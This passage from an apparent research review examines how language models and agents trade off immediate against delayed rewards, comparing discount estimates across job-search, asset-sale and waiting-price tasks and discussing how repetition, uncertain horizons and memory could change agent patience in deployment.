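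Even a β of 0.8 per day corresponds to a discount rate of more than 8,000% a year. The commercial models that chose between dated sums of money had rates of about 4% to 11%. The studies tested different models, but a gap this large suggests the job-search β measures something besides impatience.

The wording of the problem also changed the estimates. The researchers also described it as the sale of a financial asset that pays a dividend, intending to keep the mathematics the same. The table shows the β their regression gives each model for typical benefits and wages.

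| Model | Job search | Asset sale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Phi 4 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

Even the models' ranking by patience changed between tasks. OLMo 2 was the most patient when selling an asset and the second least patient when looking for work. Cook and colleagues found that many models recognised the job-search version as a textbook problem, so familiarity may explain some of the difference.

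A simple rule could also produce unstable estimates of β. Suppose a model accepts any offer above the average wage of 200, and offers have a standard deviation of 40. The average gain from the next offer is then about 16. The formula gives a β of 0.76 when the benefit is 150, 0.56 when it is 180 and 0.38 when it is 190, although the model follows the same rule each time and never discounts anything.

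Four of the seven models in the table partly fit this explanation. For Mistral Small 3.2 and the three versions of Phi 4, the estimated β fell as the benefit increased and rose with the average wage, as it would under the rule. A fixed discount factor would have stayed the same. But under the rule, β should also have fallen when offers were more spread out, and it mostly didn't, so the rule is at best part of the explanation.

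Personas had almost no effect on the job-search choices. In Gemma 3, they explained about two thirds of the variation in how the model split money with another player but only 1% of the variation in its job-search β, so the contrast between tasks isn't just a difference between models. An instruction that changes a model's choices in one task may therefore not change them in another.

Job search resembles a patch task, because the agent decides whether to keep what it has or move on. But accepting a job ends the search, so the agent can't use the time it saves to start again. Each prompt also described the whole situation and asked about one offer, so the models never went through the search itself.

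### Prices for the same wait in two tasks

Cedro and colleagues asked six models how much a user should receive for waiting an extra hour, either for an appointment or for a food delivery. These prices allow a direct comparison between two tasks with the same delay, though they are not discount rates.

| Model | Appointment | Food delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €4.19 |
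| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €5.93 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €23.18 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | under €0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €52.47 |

All the models except Mixtral charged at least three times as much when the user was waiting for food as they did in the appointment task, which is reasonable for a hungry user. Those five models ranked in the same order on both tasks, so a tester could have used the appointment prices to predict which of them would charge more for food, but not how much they would charge.

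That order held when the models reasoned before answering about the appointment, but not when the user asked in the first person. Llama's price for the appointment was €0.96 in English, €6.14 in French and more than €1,000 in Chinese.

The effects of changes inside a model can also carry over from one type of question to another. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) describes steering Qwen3 with the same kind of short-term-to-long-term direction that Rios-Sialer and colleagues used. The direction came from questions without the dollar amounts and delays used in the later test, but adding it still changed the model's advice to users choosing between some money now and more later. This suggests that the model uses some of the same internal processes for both types of question, though both ask for a single answer and neither requires the model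 to wait.

### What deployment changes

The structure of an agent's choices usually changes between testing and real work. Researchers have tested some of these changes, but mostly in tasks where patience was not the main subject.

An agent that faces the same temptation many times has more chances to give in. In the marshmallow runs, 12.5% of agents ate at the first decision and 24.1% had eaten by the end, so a test of only the first decision would have undercounted the impatient agents. This comparison partly tests whether results from a single question carry over to many turns. None of these experiments ran a full test, which would fit a discount rate to a model's answers to single questions, then use it to predict when the same model gives in over many turns with the same rewards.

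The agent may also not know when its work will end. In the public goods example with the copying partner, an agent with a δ of 0.9 should contribute if the game is certain to continue. If the game has a 50% chance of stopping after each round, the value of the next round's return falls to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36, less than the 0.4 that the token costs, so the agent should not contribute. Abels and colleagues always disclosed the number of rounds, so their results can't show whether language models make this adjustment.

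Cook and colleagues varied the chance that the job search would end on any given day. A higher chance should make a worker accept a lower wage. Most models' lowest acceptable wage barely changed, and OLMo 2's rose instead of falling. The models' answers seem to have depended little on the stated risk, at least in a single prompt. The experiment had no version with a known final day for comparison.

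When a task repeats, the better choice can depend on the wait between trials, as it does in the self-control task. Suppose a support agent can earn 1 point with a 5-minute reply or 3 points with a 20-minute one. The quick reply earns more per hour if another customer is always waiting, but the thorough one earns more if the next customer arrives 10 minutes after each reply. A test with a single customer can't show whether the agent would account for this wait.

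None of the agents in these experiments could use time saved on one choice to start another. The marshmallow run ended when the agent ate, the button game always had 50 presses, and Abels and colleagues repeated their games only as separate episodes. So these studies leave open whether language agents show the patch effect. A direct test would give the same agent both layouts, with matched rewards and waits and a fixed total time.

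Memory can change an agent's choices even when the rewards stay the same. Schmied and colleagues tested this by giving models prompts with artificial histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times. The more often the button appeared, the more likely the smallest Gemma 2 model was to press it, regardless of the rewards it had given. The largest model mostly avoided this, pressing the repeated button 14% of the time. An agent with the smallest model's habit could look impatient because its history was full of quick, small rewards. Clearing that history would change its behaviour without changing how it weighs future rewards.

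That experiment varied the content of the agent's memory, but the agent always had one. Okcu and colleagues always showed their agent only the current grid, while Abels and colleagues always kept the history within a game and cleared it between games. To isolate the effect of memory on patience, a tester could run the same sequence of delayed rewards twice, once with the full history in the prompt and once with only the current offer.
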